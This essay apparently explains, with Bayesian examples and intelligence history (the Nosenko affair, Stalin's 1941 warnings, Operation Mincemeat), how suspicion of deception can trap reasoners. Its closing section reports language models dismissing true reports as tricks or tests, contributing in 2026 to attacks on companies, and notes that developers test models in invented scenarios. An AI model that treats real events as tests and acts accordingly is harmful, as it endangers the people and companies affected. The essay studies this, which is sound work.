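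Warren returned to the argument later, when the authorities were releasing people from the relocation centres. According to a newspaper story kept by Santa Cruz Public Libraries under its original headline, *Japs Must Be Watched Says Warren*, the governor of Nebraska objected that thousands had gone free without any trouble. Warren replied that this did not prove they had no intention of sabotage, because Axis warfare was timed. The absence of sabotage was not proof, but it was better evidence by then than it had been in 1942, because a timed strike has to come eventually. If the planners were equally likely to have chosen any month in a two-year period, a quiet first year would halve the odds that the plan existed. Someone can avoid this conclusion only by assuming a later date each time one passes, and then no period of peace, however long, could count as evidence against the plot.

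### A trap that looks exactly like the truth

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to everything the agent will observe. The likelihood ratio between them is then always 1, so the agent never changes the odds between them. This satisfies conservation of expected evidence.

In the fortress example, a limit of this kind already applies to a single informant. It applies to all the evidence if the commander suspects that the enemy can stage everything she might see, including the cold chimneys and the crows on the battlements. Suppose she gives this perfect trap a prior probability of 1%, ten times the probability that the garrison has really gone. As signs of departure build up, they rule out an ordinary occupied fortress, and her probability for the perfect trap rises from 1% to 91%, leaving 9% for an empty fortress. More evidence of the same sort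 can't change those final figures.

She updates correctly, so only the 1% is open to criticism. An enemy is much less likely to control everything than to control one man. If the enemy has a 5% chance of controlling each of three unconnected sources, the chance that it controls all three is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. That is an eighth of the prior probability that the garrison has gone. Three matching reports from such sources could therefore take her to about 89%, even if she assumes that an enemy who controlled all three would certainly send them.

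She can easily overlook how improbable these assumptions are together. She decides that the informant is a plant, then that the shepherd who agrees with him is a plant too, and then that the deserter is another. Each decision relies on an assumption with a 5% probability, and each seems natural after the one before. But she ends up believing in a conspiracy to which she would have given 1 chance in 8,000 if anyone had described it to her at the start.

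### Agents who are unsure what the signals mean

According to a theorem associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it from informative signals. Two agents who see the same signals should then end up agreeing, however much they disagreed at first. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how much this depends on the agents knowing what the signals mean.

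The paper's main example can be retold with two officers who watch the fortress every night and record whether the wall is dark. The first officer expects the wall to be dark on 70% of nights if the garrison has gone, and on 30% if it hasn't. The second expects 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that their own figures are right to within half a percentage point, and leaves a 1% chance that darkness has nothing to do with the garrison, in which case every frequency is equally likely.

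Suppose the first officer starts with a probability of one third that the garrison has gone, the second starts with two thirds, and the wall is dark on exactly 70% of nights over a very long watch. The first officer expected 70%, and the likelihood ratio for her is about 9,900, so she becomes almost certain that the garrison has gone. The second officer expected 72%. After so many nights he can't attribute the difference to chance, so he concludes that darkness isn't evidence either way and returns to two thirds. They end up a third apart. If the wall had been dark on 72% of nights, he would have become certain and she would have returned to one third, leaving them two thirds apart. Whatever the frequency, they end up at least about a third apart.

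Before the watch begins, each officer is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about as sure that the other won't. They will also come to agree about how often the wall will be dark in future, so they can't settle their disagreement by checking whose predictions come true.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this fragility is general. In any model where the agents are certain what the signals mean, adding an arbitrarily small doubt can produce lasting disagreement, provided the doubt has a suitable shape and each agent regards every long-run frequency as possible whatever the truth is. In one family of cases, where the agents expect different frequencies, the result depends on how fast the probability of a surprise falls as the surprise gets bigger. The disagreement disappears as the doubt shrinks if the probability falls as fast as in a normal distribution, but some remains if it falls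 more slowly, as a power of the surprise's size. For example, if it falls with the square of the size, two officers who both start at 50% but expect 70% and 90% will each foresee ending up about ten percentage points apart, however small the doubt. The officers may agree closely for a long time before they diverge, because a short run of signals gives only a rough frequency.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) restates this odd result. Agents who are dogmatic about how the signals arise will reach agreement, provided that the signals can distinguish the possible truths, but a little open-mindedness about the signals can prevent it. Such open-mindedness is still sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof of a secret nuclear programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that something was wrong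 with the measurements.

The theorem shows that two people can share all their evidence forever, make no mistakes and still disagree, because they have slightly different ideas of what would count as an uninformative signal. The commander should expect at least as much trouble with an informant who may be lying. But the theorem does not show that suspicion prevents an individual from learning, because neither officer suspects an enemy and each expects to learn the truth.

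### Deciding in advance to ignore the evidence

By 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke had found an argument that seems to justify ignoring all contrary evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets it out step by step. Suppose the commander knows the garrison is inside, because she saw it on the walls this morning.

1. If she knows one thing, knows that it entails another, and draws the conclusion for that reason, then she knows the other thing too.
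2. If the garrison is inside, any evidence that it has gone is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She knows that the garrison is inside, and she knows step 2.
4. So she knows that any evidence that it has gone is misleading.
5. If she knows that a certain kind of action leads to a result that she wants above all to avoid, she should resolve now never to act in that way.
6. What she wants above all to avoid is gaining a false belief or losing a true one. So she should resolve now not to be influenced by any evidence that the garrison has gone.

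The conclusion looks absurd even though every premise looks harmless. The standard reply comes from Gilbert Harman, who published a version of the puzzle in 1973 and says that new evidence can destroy old knowledge. The commander may know this morning that any contrary evidence would be misleading. But if a good scout tells her tonight that the fortress is empty, she may no longer know that the garrison is inside, and then she no longer knows that the scout's report is misleading.

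If a commander is 99.9% sure that the garrison is inside and the trustworthy scout then reports that it has gone, the chance that he is wrong is 53%. She may think the chance is 99.9%, but that figure is only her prior, which doesn't take his report into account.

Kripke did not think Harman had solved the problem, because Kripke was asking about a resolution made in advance. If the commander resolves this morning to ignore all scouts, and does so, it doesn't matter that listening to them would have made her lose her knowledge. Kripke also granted that a dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

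*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* goes further and accepts the conclusion for things a person really does know. It distinguishes what someone should do given the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. In the first sense, a dying woman should drink from a cup that contains the cure, even if she has no idea what is in it. In the same sense, the commander should ignore evidence against a true belief. The paper adds that if she knows that she knows, she should ignore it in the second sense as well. This is hard to use as a policy because a mistaken commander will usually believe that she knows, and she will follow the same advice. Step 5 is sound only for someone with no chance of being wrong, and the resolution does harm in exactly the cases where the commander is wrong.

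### Warnings about what others will say

Often someone else gives the listener a reason to dismiss contrary reports before they arrive. The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term evidential preemption for remarks of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". His chapter *Evidential Preemption* argues that whenever it is rational for a listener to accept p from the speaker, it is also rational to accept the warning about the opponents. When the opponents then say q, their testimony has lost its force, because the listener has already taken it into account. Begby calls this "epistemic inoculation".

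Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, quotes two of Begby's arguments for this view. The first is that a listener's reasons for trusting a speaker about p are also reasons for trusting the speaker's judgement of all the evidence about p, including the opponents' evidence. The second is that evidence has the most effect when it is surprising, and the warning has made the opponents' evidence unsurprising.

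The second argument needs some care, because expected evidence can still have a high likelihood ratio. A warning weakens a report by making the report more likely if its claim is false. Suppose deserters would tell the commander that the fortress is empty with probability 0.9 if it is empty and 0.01 if it isn't. Their report would have a likelihood ratio of 90. An adviser then warns her that the garrison is inside and that the enemy is about to send false deserters. If the warning is true, deserters will come with probability 0.9 even though the garrison is there, and the ratio drops to 1. If she gives the warning a 50% chance of being true, the ratio is still only about 2. Even a 10% chance lowers it to about 9.

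Butzer objects that the warning itself gives the listener no reason to discount people who disagree. He imagines asking a stranger for the time and being told that it is 2 o'clock but that other people may say it is 4. The listener should now trust the stranger less. If a passer-by gives her opinion of a Supreme Court decision and warns that others will disagree, her warning is no reason to discount their opinions. If a professor of constitutional law says the same thing, her expertise gives the listener reason to discount what he hears in a bar, but not the opinion of an equally eminent professor on the other side.

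Butzer seems right about his cases, in which the speaker mentions only that others disagree. But the commander's adviser has also said that the deserters are working for the enemy, and a claim like that can weaken a report even when the commander only half believes it. Begby treats discrediting a source as a separate kind of preemption, which Butzer leaves aside. Butzer and Begby also disagree less than they seem to about who can become unreachable, because if preemption works only on listeners who already trust the speaker more than the opponents, it will still work on the members of a cult.

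### Echo chambers

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members don't hear outside voices, from echo chambers, whose members may hear them but have learned from other members to distrust anyone outside. Exposure to outside evidence can burst a bubble, but Nguyen says it may make an echo chamber worse.

In the example of the deserters, suppose the commander gave the adviser's warning a 50% chance of being true before they arrived. If she considers only the possibilities above, their arrival raises that probability to about 99%. Their report should have shown her the truth, but instead it makes her trust the man who told her not to believe it, and she will take his next warning more seriously.

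But she has overlooked that an adviser who knew the garrison had gone and wanted to hide it would have given her the same warning, because he would have expected honest deserters to bring the news. Their arrival doesn't distinguish him from an honest adviser. The same is true of a cult leader who tells his followers that their families will call him a fraud. The families will say this whether he is a fraud or a prophet with jealous enemies. He deserves credit for a correct prediction only if it would probably have failed had he been lying.

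Forgetting this is a mistake, but a member who remembers it may still be stuck if she trusted the leader strongly enough at the beginning. Nguyen thinks people in an echo chamber may reason conscientiously and still go wrong because of whom they have learned to trust.

### Trapped priors

Some beliefs seem to grow stronger when a person meets evidence against them. For example, a man who is terrified of dogs spends an hour in a room with a calm, friendly one and comes out more frightened. One explanation is that perception combines sensory input with expectations. If he is sure enough that dogs are dangerous, he will experience a wagging tail as a threat and remember one more threatening dog. Such a belief is called a trapped prior. The idea would also explain why some partisans become more extreme as they learn more, since they hear something sinister in reasonable remarks from the other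 side.

Critics of this account reply that a strong prior alone cannot make the man more afraid when the dog wags its tail. If a wagging tail is twice as likely from a harmless dog as from a dangerous one, it should halve his odds that the dog is dangerous, whether he started at 50% or 99%. The odds end up higher if his prior was stronger, but they should fall either way. To become more afraid, he must count his prior twice, by using it to interpret the wagging tail and then treating that interpretation as new evidence for it.

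The commander could make the same mistake with a ledger of informants. Her 5% comes from this ledger, which lists five plants among 100 men. Ten new informants, unconnected to each other, then tell her one after another that the fortress is empty. Each time, she calculates that the man is about 96% likely to be a plant, records him as one and forgets his report. After the tenth, the ledger lists 15 plants among 110 men, or 14%, and her belief that the garrison has gone is still 1 in 1,000.

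If she had kept the reports instead of her verdicts on them, she would have reached 26% after the second man and 87% after the third. She would also have reconsidered the earlier men, because if the fortress is probably empty, they were probably honest. The ledger prevents this because it records a 96% probability as a fact, and updating separately loses the same information.

Counting the same evidence twice is a mistake in reasoning, not just bad luck with assumptions, but it may be a common one, since people seldom remember all the evidence behind a judgement. Fears may also persist for other reasons. For example, a person who has counted nothing twice may still fear dogs because he has never considered the true explanation, that they are safe. He may not have considered it because "dangerous, but behaving itself today" explains each calm dog well enough.

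### Tests that the agent never makes

So far the evidence has reached the commander whatever she does. She could settle the question by going to the gate, but her fear of a trap may stop her. Suppose each month of the siege is worth 1 to her, an empty fortress would be worth 2 a month, and walking into an ambush would leave her with nothing from then on. Then she should go only if she thinks an ambush is less than 50% likely. At 98% she stays in camp, and if she sees nothing informative from there, she will still be at 98% next month and will stay again.

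By keeping away from the gate, she would have avoided an ambush whether or not one was waiting there. The likelihood ratio of her continued safety is therefore 1, though it may also seem to confirm that she was right to be cautious.

Economists have found the same thing in games that people play repeatedly. Acemoglu and colleagues mention research on situations that never arise because everyone avoids them. Players can disagree forever about what would happen in those situations, and superstitions can survive because nobody tests them.

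*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The paper shows how a "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any chosen computable course of action. The prior puts a great deal of weight on environments where a single departure from that course sends the agent to "hell", meaning that it never receives any reward again. As long as AIXI expects more than some small reward from staying on course, it will never depart, so it will never find out that there is no hell, even though it has unlimited computing power and has not ruled out the truth.

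In ordinary life the problem is usually one-sided feedback. Someone who trusts a dishonest person finds out, often painfully, but someone who refuses to trust an honest person doesn't find out that they were wrong. People therefore tend to correct misplaced trust but not misplaced suspicion.

Suppose the commander uses a new informant only if at least 60% of those she has tried so far were honest. She has tried five, and three were honest, while 80% of all available informants are honest. If the next one betrays her, her record falls to three in six, and she stops using informants for good. If he is honest, she continues, but later betrayals could still make her stop. The chance that she eventually stops is about 43%. If she does, she will believe for the rest of her life that only 50% to 60% of informants are honest. If she could learn whether the informants she turned away were honest,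 her estimate would approach 80% whatever happened at the start.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested this explanation of cynicism in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They generally underestimated how many would honour their trust, even when paid for accurate estimates. Those who learned how every stranger had behaved, including the ones they had refused to trust, became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. So part of the participants' cynicism came from not learning how the strangers they refused to trust had behaved.

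Refusing a test can still be the right decision. If approaching the gate really would destroy the commander's army, she should not do it to satisfy her curiosity. But she should not treat the years she spent avoiding it as evidence that it was a trap.

### When the source really is an enemy

The case for suspicion is stronger than these failures suggest. Some sources really are under hostile control, and a listener they can persuade is in danger. Suppose an enemy agent says "abandoned" every night whatever the truth is, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1, but the commander, wanting to be fair, uses 1.1. This makes almost no difference after one night, but over a hundred nights it multiplies her odds by nearly 14,000 and leaves her 93% sure that an occupied fortress is empty. An enemy who can repeat himself as often as he likes can exploit even a tiny error in her estimate of him. A firm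 rule to ignore everything such a source says about the fortress is safer than carefully weighing each night's report, and this may be a case where Kripke's dogmatic strategy is rational.

The same defence applies to groups. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* argues that people who seek out an echo chamber are not necessarily reasoning badly, and that an echo chamber might be their best protection where misinformation is systematic. Someone surrounded by paid liars is right to listen mainly to a few people she has good reason to trust. Whether she has good reason depends on the particular people. The CIA struggled to decide whether to trust the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko, whom some of its officers took for a plant.

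A belief may be true even if no report from an enemy-controlled source could change it. The garrison is inside on 999 nights in 1,000, and a commander who ignores a known enemy agent will be right on all of them. But she would believe the same thing on the remaining night, so she avoids being misled by his lies but learns nothing about the fortress by ignoring him. To learn about it, she needs evidence he does not control, and she has to be willing to change her mind because of it.

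## Suspected plants in intelligence history

In 1964 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet security service, the KGB, defected to the United States. Some CIA officers decided that the KGB had sent him. They kept him in solitary confinement for three and a half years, during which they came to doubt nearly every other Soviet source the agency had. In 1976 the CIA ordered a reinvestigation, led by a retired officer, John Hart. The resulting study, *The Monster Plot*, quotes the original cables and memos at length. It acknowledges that it contains opinions, and its title is the sceptics' name for the theory, so it isn't neutral, but the memos it quotes are damaging even without its commentary.

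### Golitsyn's warning

The story starts with another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, who defected in December 1961. He told the CIA that the KGB was running an enormous disinformation programme, that it had an agent high up in the CIA, and that it would probably mount an operation to discredit him. Early in 1962 the agency had him diagnosed as a "paranoid personality". It worried that this might interrupt the interviews but did not treat the diagnosis as a reason to doubt his theories.

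His audience had good reasons to listen. Kim Philby and George Blake had spied for the Soviets inside British intelligence, and Heinz Felfe had done so inside West German intelligence. Some CIA officers believed that the KGB had let Felfe expose several valuable KGB operations to build his reputation, and the CIA study finds some truth in this. If the KGB had done that, it might well give a planted defector true secrets to hand over.

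Nosenko first approached the CIA in June 1962 in Geneva, where he was guarding a Soviet delegation at a disarmament conference. He said a woman had stolen 900 Swiss francs of official money from him, and he offered two secrets for 2,000 francs. He said that the KGB had recruited an American army sergeant at the Moscow embassy, and that a Soviet official the CIA thought it had recruited was really working for the KGB. Both statements turned out to be true. Within days, his two case officers cabled that he had "conclusively proved" that he was genuine.

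One of them, Tennent Bagley, flew home with the tapes. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, gave him ten or fifteen volumes of Golitsyn's interviews to read over a weekend. By the end of the weekend, Bagley thought Nosenko was a plant.

Golitsyn's opinion of Nosenko's information was partly an echo of Bagley's. The CIA disguised the information as an anonymous letter from a KGB man. Before asking Golitsyn what he made of it, Bagley told him it was quite possibly the start of a disinformation operation, perhaps connected with Golitsyn's own defection. Golitsyn agreed. Bagley then mentioned that the source had done nothing to discredit Golitsyn, and had even said that the KGB was upset to lose him. Golitsyn replied that the KGB might be building up trust before it passed something harmful, or planning to kidnap him. He could explain the evidence whichever way it pointed. He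 also deserved little credit for foreseeing a suspicious new source, because genuine defectors were likely to turn up too.

From then on, the CIA's Soviet division saw nearly everything Nosenko did as part of a plot. He helped identify William Vassall, a British Admiralty official who was spying for the KGB. The division discounted this because Golitsyn had already supplied a vaguer lead, so the British would have caught Vassall sooner or later. When Nosenko's information matched another source's, the division began to suspect the other source. In January 1964 a CIA officer went behind a bar to pour drinks, and Nosenko smiled and said, "You are the barman." Nosenko's code name had once been AEBARMAN, and the officer feared that someone inside the CIA had given the name to the KGB.

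### A confession or nothing

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in February 1964. He said that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had shot President Kennedy a little over two months earlier. The Soviet government would have wanted Americans to hear that whether or not it was involved in the assassination.

David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, planned to welcome Nosenko warmly while preparing to break him. Richard Helms, who ran clandestine operations and later the agency, approved the plan. FBI officers on the case thought Nosenko was genuine.

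On 4 April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko a polygraph test. The division had instructed the operator to tell him that he had failed, whatever the result, so the announced failure had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was equally likely whether or not he was a plant. To frighten him, the examiners also attached a machine that they said would read his brain waves. The operator reported that Nosenko was a Soviet agent. In 1966 a senior examiner reviewed the charts and called this conclusion "a gross misinterpretation", partly because some of the statements counted as lies were ones the CIA knew were true. The division still cited the test in later papers as evidence of his guilt, without mentioning the conditions.

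Guards took Yuri Nosenko from the polygraph test to an attic room in a safe house. In August 1965 the CIA moved him to a windowless concrete vault with metal-lined walls, built for him. The CIA allowed him one book a week until November, then none. Early in 1966 he reported hearing voices, threatened suicide and said he feared he was going mad. David Murphy, the head of the CIA's Soviet Russia Division, wrote of "hopeful signs" that the isolation was working.

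The interrogation plan of November 1964 listed three possible outcomes: Nosenko might confess fully, admit something and fall back on a second cover story, or hold out, in which case the interrogators would leave him alone for several months and then try again. The plan did not include the possibility that he was telling the truth. Later that month Murphy wrote that if Nosenko would not confess and failed to convince them ("which he can't"), the government would detain him indefinitely.

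If a confession would have supported the theory that Nosenko was a plant, then by conservation of expected evidence his refusal to confess had to count against it, though only weakly if a real plant would probably hold out too. Murphy had written before the confinement began that he did not expect Nosenko ever to cooperate completely, so he could reasonably see the denials as weak evidence. But then he had little reason to expect to learn anything from the interrogation. A confession would not have helped much either, because an innocent man might well have confessed to get out of the vault.

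In November 1964, Bagley told Helms that many other important sources were KGB provocations, and that the CIA's entire counterintelligence effort "may be contaminated and useless". The division exempted only Golitsyn from suspicion, although he too had supported part of Nosenko's story by confirming that Nosenko was a KGB officer.

### Heuer's five ways of judging a deception

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet cases during the affair, came to believe in the plot in 1965 but later changed his mind. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, by 1975 he feared that his position on Nosenko would block his career in operations. He later wrote an analysis of the case that distinguished five ways of deciding whether a source is part of a deception.

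| Approach | What it looks at | Its verdict on Nosenko |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Whether the enemy had a reason to deceive | Plant |
| Anomalies | Contradictions and oddities in the source's story | Plant |
| Litmus test | Whether he agrees with a source the agency already trusts | Plant |
| Cost accounting | Whether he gave away more than the enemy would sacrifice | Genuine |
| Predictions | Whether events turn out as the deception theory implies | Genuine, though nobody applied it formally |

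If the KGB had an agent inside the CIA, it would have wanted to distract investigators from Golitsyn's leads, which would have given it a motive to send Nosenko as a plant. Long after Heuer had rejected that theory, he still thought it would have been irresponsible not to consider it seriously. But a motive only made it more likely that the KGB would try some deception, and the KGB would have had the same motive if Nosenko had been an honest defector.

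Bagley set out the anomalies in a paper of about a thousand pages. Heuer says they all had innocent explanations, including sloppy translation, inadequate questioning, coincidence, Nosenko's unusual personality and the way the CIA had treated him. Angleton's staff had no Russian linguist available for the case, and Nosenko was drinking enormously during the early interviews. The anomalies are strong evidence that Nosenko was a plant only if a genuine defector, questioned in this way, would have contradicted himself less often than a plant. That isn't obvious, since the KGB could have rehearsed a plant. The interrogators answered that Nosenko's superiors had briefed him badly.

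The litmus test used Golitsyn as its standard, which Heuer thinks was a mistake. Later sources who knew the KGB well said it was genuinely distressed by Nosenko's defection and would not have been willing to use a staff officer as a false defector. By Golitsyn's standard these sources were suspect too, so anyone who knew the truth and told it would have failed the test.

Bruce Solie, an officer in the CIA's Office of Security, assessed Nosenko by how much the KGB would have given away if he were a plant. Solie questioned him again in a friendly way and concentrated on what Nosenko knew. Nosenko gave information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 Soviet agents or contacts, and identified or gave leads to some 238 Americans the KGB had taken an interest in. The FBI opened at least nine new cases as a result of Solie's work. Golitsyn had said only that the American embassy in Moscow was bugged,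 but Nosenko said which offices had microphones and where. The State Department tore out the walls and found 52 microphones, 47 of which still worked.

Believers in what Heuer calls the "master plot" thought the value of Nosenko's information showed only how large the coming deception would be. If he reported an operation that someone else had already revealed, he had given away nothing, and if he reported a new one, they could not confirm it. Yet in March 1964 the division had also argued that his information was too meagre for a man of his position, and that this alone cast doubt on him. It could not consistently hold both good and poor information against him. A later CIA reviewer called the division's statements about the meagre information incorrect and noted that it had not consulted any of the three officers qualified to judge.

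Nobody knew how much the KGB was willing to lose, which Heuer admits is the weakness of cost accounting. It works in routine cases but may fail when the stakes are highest, because the enemy will then give up the most. His best argument is therefore about the KGB's total losses. The plot theory required many sources besides Nosenko to be false, and together they had given away a vast amount. Suppose an officer was 90% sure of the plot, and thought the KGB would be half as likely to allow each major loss if there was a plot as if there wasn't. After ten such losses, he should have been less than 1% sure. The figures are invented and treat the losses as independent, but a KGB that had already given up nine major secrets should have been more reluctant to give up a tenth. Heuer says the firmest believers instead concluded from each new loss that the deception must be even bigger.

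A former chief of the division's counterintelligence group told Heuer that his own doubts began when he learned that a senior East European officer had been supplying the CIA with important military documents for many years. A Soviet agent high up in the CIA would presumably have stopped this.

Neither side used this argument in its formal studies of Nosenko. Both had tacitly agreed to judge him without considering the master plot, although nearly everyone recognised that the plot theory would collapse if he was genuine. Officers on both sides therefore updated their views of the plot and of Nosenko separately. When evidence from other sources made the plot less likely, they did not revise their opinion of him.

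The theory that Nosenko was a Soviet plant implied several predictions, but nobody wrote them down. Nosenko should have broken under interrogation, investigators should have found a Soviet agent in the CIA, and Nosenko's leads should have led nowhere. He did not break, and nobody found such an agent. Some leads did lead nowhere, but a significant number exposed valuable KGB agents. Heuer thinks explicit predictions would have made these failures much harder to explain away.

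### Bagley's objection

The CIA eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine. According to a CIA study, the theory that he was a plant arose from faulty records of the first conversations, misunderstandings about his life and an assumption of disinformation that came before the evidence.

Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was a genuine defector. When Hart visited him in 1976, Bagley asked whether any new evidence confirmed Nosenko's story, and Hart said no. Heuer thinks Hart was wrong, because the years of good intelligence from other sources were new evidence against the plot. In his 2007 book *Spy Wars*, Bagley still argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect its agents. He had always maintained that Nosenko's leads were mostly stale, and that Nosenko did not know things anyone with his supposed career would have known.

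The case against Nosenko has some merit. The cruelty of his confinement is not evidence that he was honest, and a plant can supply true information, as Felfe's career suggests. Some of Nosenko's leads were also worthless. But a KGB that wanted to give away as little as possible had no need to tell the Americans exactly which walls to open, and Bagley's argument from gaps in Nosenko's knowledge relies on the same poor interviews as the other anomalies. The evidence strongly favors Nosenko but does not prove he was genuine.

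### Stalin and the warnings of 1941

On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union with about three million men and took it by surprise. By one count, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings, according to Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*. Murphy, who had run the CIA's Soviet division while Nosenko was in the vault, wrote the book in retirement. It describes how Stalin dismissed true reports as disinformation.

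Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack until Germany had dealt with Britain, and he had some reason to think so. Hill (2010), in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*, grants that a war on two fronts was arguably folly for Germany, which was already receiving Soviet supplies without fighting for them. But the folly of an attack is evidence that it won't happen only if the attacker also sees it as folly.

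At least two governments had reasons to deceive Stalin. Britain badly needed the Soviet Union in the war, so Churchill might have sent a warning whether or not it was true. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, later asked, reasonably, how anyone could have trusted Churchill on the matter. Yet Stalin was least suspicious of Hitler, who had the most to gain by lying. Germany, if it meant to attack, would send reassurance. Murphy prints two letters in which Hitler tells Stalin that German troops were in the east to keep them safe from British bombing, and gives his word of honour that he will not attack. Steury acknowledges that some may doubt the letters' authenticity. If they are authentic, they should not have reassured Stalin at all, because Hitler had more reason to write them if he was about to invade than if he was not.

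Stalin also had sources that the British did not run. One Soviet agent worked at German air force headquarters and another in the economics ministry. By the end of April both had reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack. On 16 June Stalin wrote that the agent at air force headquarters was not a source but a "disinformer". When an informant in Prague predicted an invasion in the second half of June, Stalin wrote "English provocation!" on the report, according to another review of *What Stalin Knew*.

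The good warnings are easier to pick out now than they were then. According to HistoryNet, Soviet military intelligence posts in Eastern Europe sent some false reports. One agent said that Hitler would declare war in March 1941 and later gave a provisional date of 20 May, and both predictions were wrong. These errors didn't show whether the plan was real or invented, because either kind can be postponed. Steury adds that German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily related to an invasion.

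Soviet intelligence could check warnings of a German invasion independently by observing the German army. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, wrote that talk of an unavoidable war that spring had to be considered disinformation from English and German intelligence. On 5 May he reported that between 103 and 107 German divisions were concentrated against the Soviet Union. German aircraft were also flying reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. The British could have forged documents but not a build-up of this size, so it ruled out the idea that they had invented the whole threat. It did not prove that Hitler would attack, because he might have been bluffing to extract concessions.

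Stalin only partly applied this check. He sent more troops west, and in May his commanders drafted a plan to strike first, but he would not put the frontier forces on proper alert. Molotov defended this by arguing that if the Soviets had heeded the warnings and given Hitler the slightest excuse, he would have attacked sooner. This is a serious argument about how to respond to the warnings, but it gives no reason to think they were false, and it does not apply to quiet precautions. Hill thinks a defensive deployment, with even part of the army ready, would have let far more Soviet troops fight effectively in the first weeks.

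Stalin had also made his own intelligence less reliable. Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor, insisted on telling him the truth and lost his post in 1940. The secret police shot him in October 1941. Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin, and prospered. After that, Stalin could learn very little from an intelligence summary that agreed with him, since he would probably have received it whether or not it was true. According to Mallinson (2021), when Stalin heard of the invasion, he first insisted that it must be German generals rattling their sabres without Hitler's approval.

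### Operation Mincemeat

The Germans were not suspicious enough of a British plant in the spring of 1943, when the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily. British intelligence officers dressed the body of a homeless Welshman as a Major Martin and arranged for it to turn up on the Spanish coast with letters from senior commanders. The letters indicated that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia, and that Sicily was only a decoy. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, his pockets also held theatre ticket stubs, a tailor's complaint about late payment and a receipt for an engagement ring.

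Spanish officials let German intelligence copy the letters. On 11 May Alexis von Roenne, the German army's chief intelligence analyst, called the circumstances and contents "absolutely convincing proof" that the letters were reliable. Macintyre, in *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026), an extract from his history of the operation, finds von Roenne's confidence very strange. Von Roenne's department normally distrusted uncorroborated reports from the Abwehr, the military intelligence service that had obtained the letters. He had only a second-hand account of the discovery. No German had examined the body, and the Germans had held the original letters for one hour, too short for forensic tests.

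The British feared an examination of the body more than any other check. The man had died from eating rat poison, and the planners had argued about whether an autopsy would detect it. If the Germans had insisted on a thorough examination, they might have learned that Major Martin had not drowned.

In Operation Mincemeat, the Germans could also have asked what a British deception would look like, and it would have looked like the documents they found. A forger can easily supply ticket stubs and an unpaid bill, and the letters contained nothing important that the Germans could verify before the landings. The planners had also chosen a believable lie, because Hitler already worried about an Allied landing in the Balkans. By contrast, the Americans could check Nosenko's report of microphones by searching the walls.

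Von Roenne thought about deception mainly as something for Germany to do. He wondered whether the British knew he had read the letters, decided they probably could not be sure, and proposed pretending to reinforce Sicily so that the British would keep to their plan.

The letters' reference to a decoy gave the Germans a reason to discount true reports in advance, because anyone who believed the letters would mistake real preparations against Sicily for the decoy. Hitler moved troops from France to Greece, as Andrews recounts for History.com, and the Allies landed in Sicily in July.

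Von Roenne loathed Hitler, and Macintyre thinks it quite possible that he never believed the letters and passed them on to damage the German war effort. This is speculation, but if it is correct, the German high command had an anti-reliable source in its own headquarters and needed a second analyst even more than an autopsy.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

Reading more of these stories will not show how often a surprising report is a trap, because only some kinds of cases become well known. Mincemeat is famous because it worked, and the warnings of 1941 are famous because they were true and Stalin ignored them. Historians rarely write books about planted letters that the target threw away, and they cannot write about deceptions that nobody discovered. True reports that people believed and acted on also get little attention because they are less interesting to read about.

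Suppose an intelligence service hears from 10,000 strangers with doubtful stories, of whom 100 are plants. Historians later write about five plants who succeeded and five honest people whom nobody believed. Half the strangers in the books are plants, although the real proportion is 1%. The difference would matter to the commander at the fortress, because her informant's report is strong evidence if the chance of a plant is 1% and practically worthless if it is 50%.

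Even in known cases, it can be hard to tell whether a source was a plant or honest. During the Second World War, the Germans bought British secrets from a spy they called Cicero, the valet of the British ambassador in Turkey. *quick historical detour* (2010), a blog post, reports that Stewart Menzies, the wartime head of British secret intelligence, told an interviewer just before his death, "Of course, Cicero was under our control." Menzies might well have said this if it was true, but he had spent much of his career deceiving people and might also have said it if the valet had simply stolen the secrets without his knowledge.

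## AI systems that took real events for tricks or tests

Since late 2025, several large language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have dismissed true reports as tricks, fictions or tests. In 2026 this mistake contributed to attacks on real companies. Researchers can test how a model responds to different evidence, which historians can't do for Stalin in June 1941. They can stop a model partway through a task, change one piece of evidence and let it continue many times from the same point. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare what a model concluded with what it did.

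### Why a model has reason to expect tricks

A model learns from text that stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff, but people go on using it for months or years afterwards. It can learn of later events only through reports from users, web searches or its developer's instructions, and some of these reports will seem very unlikely. Users also try to fool models, for fun or to get round their rules, and developers test them in invented situations, so a model should give some probability to a trick.

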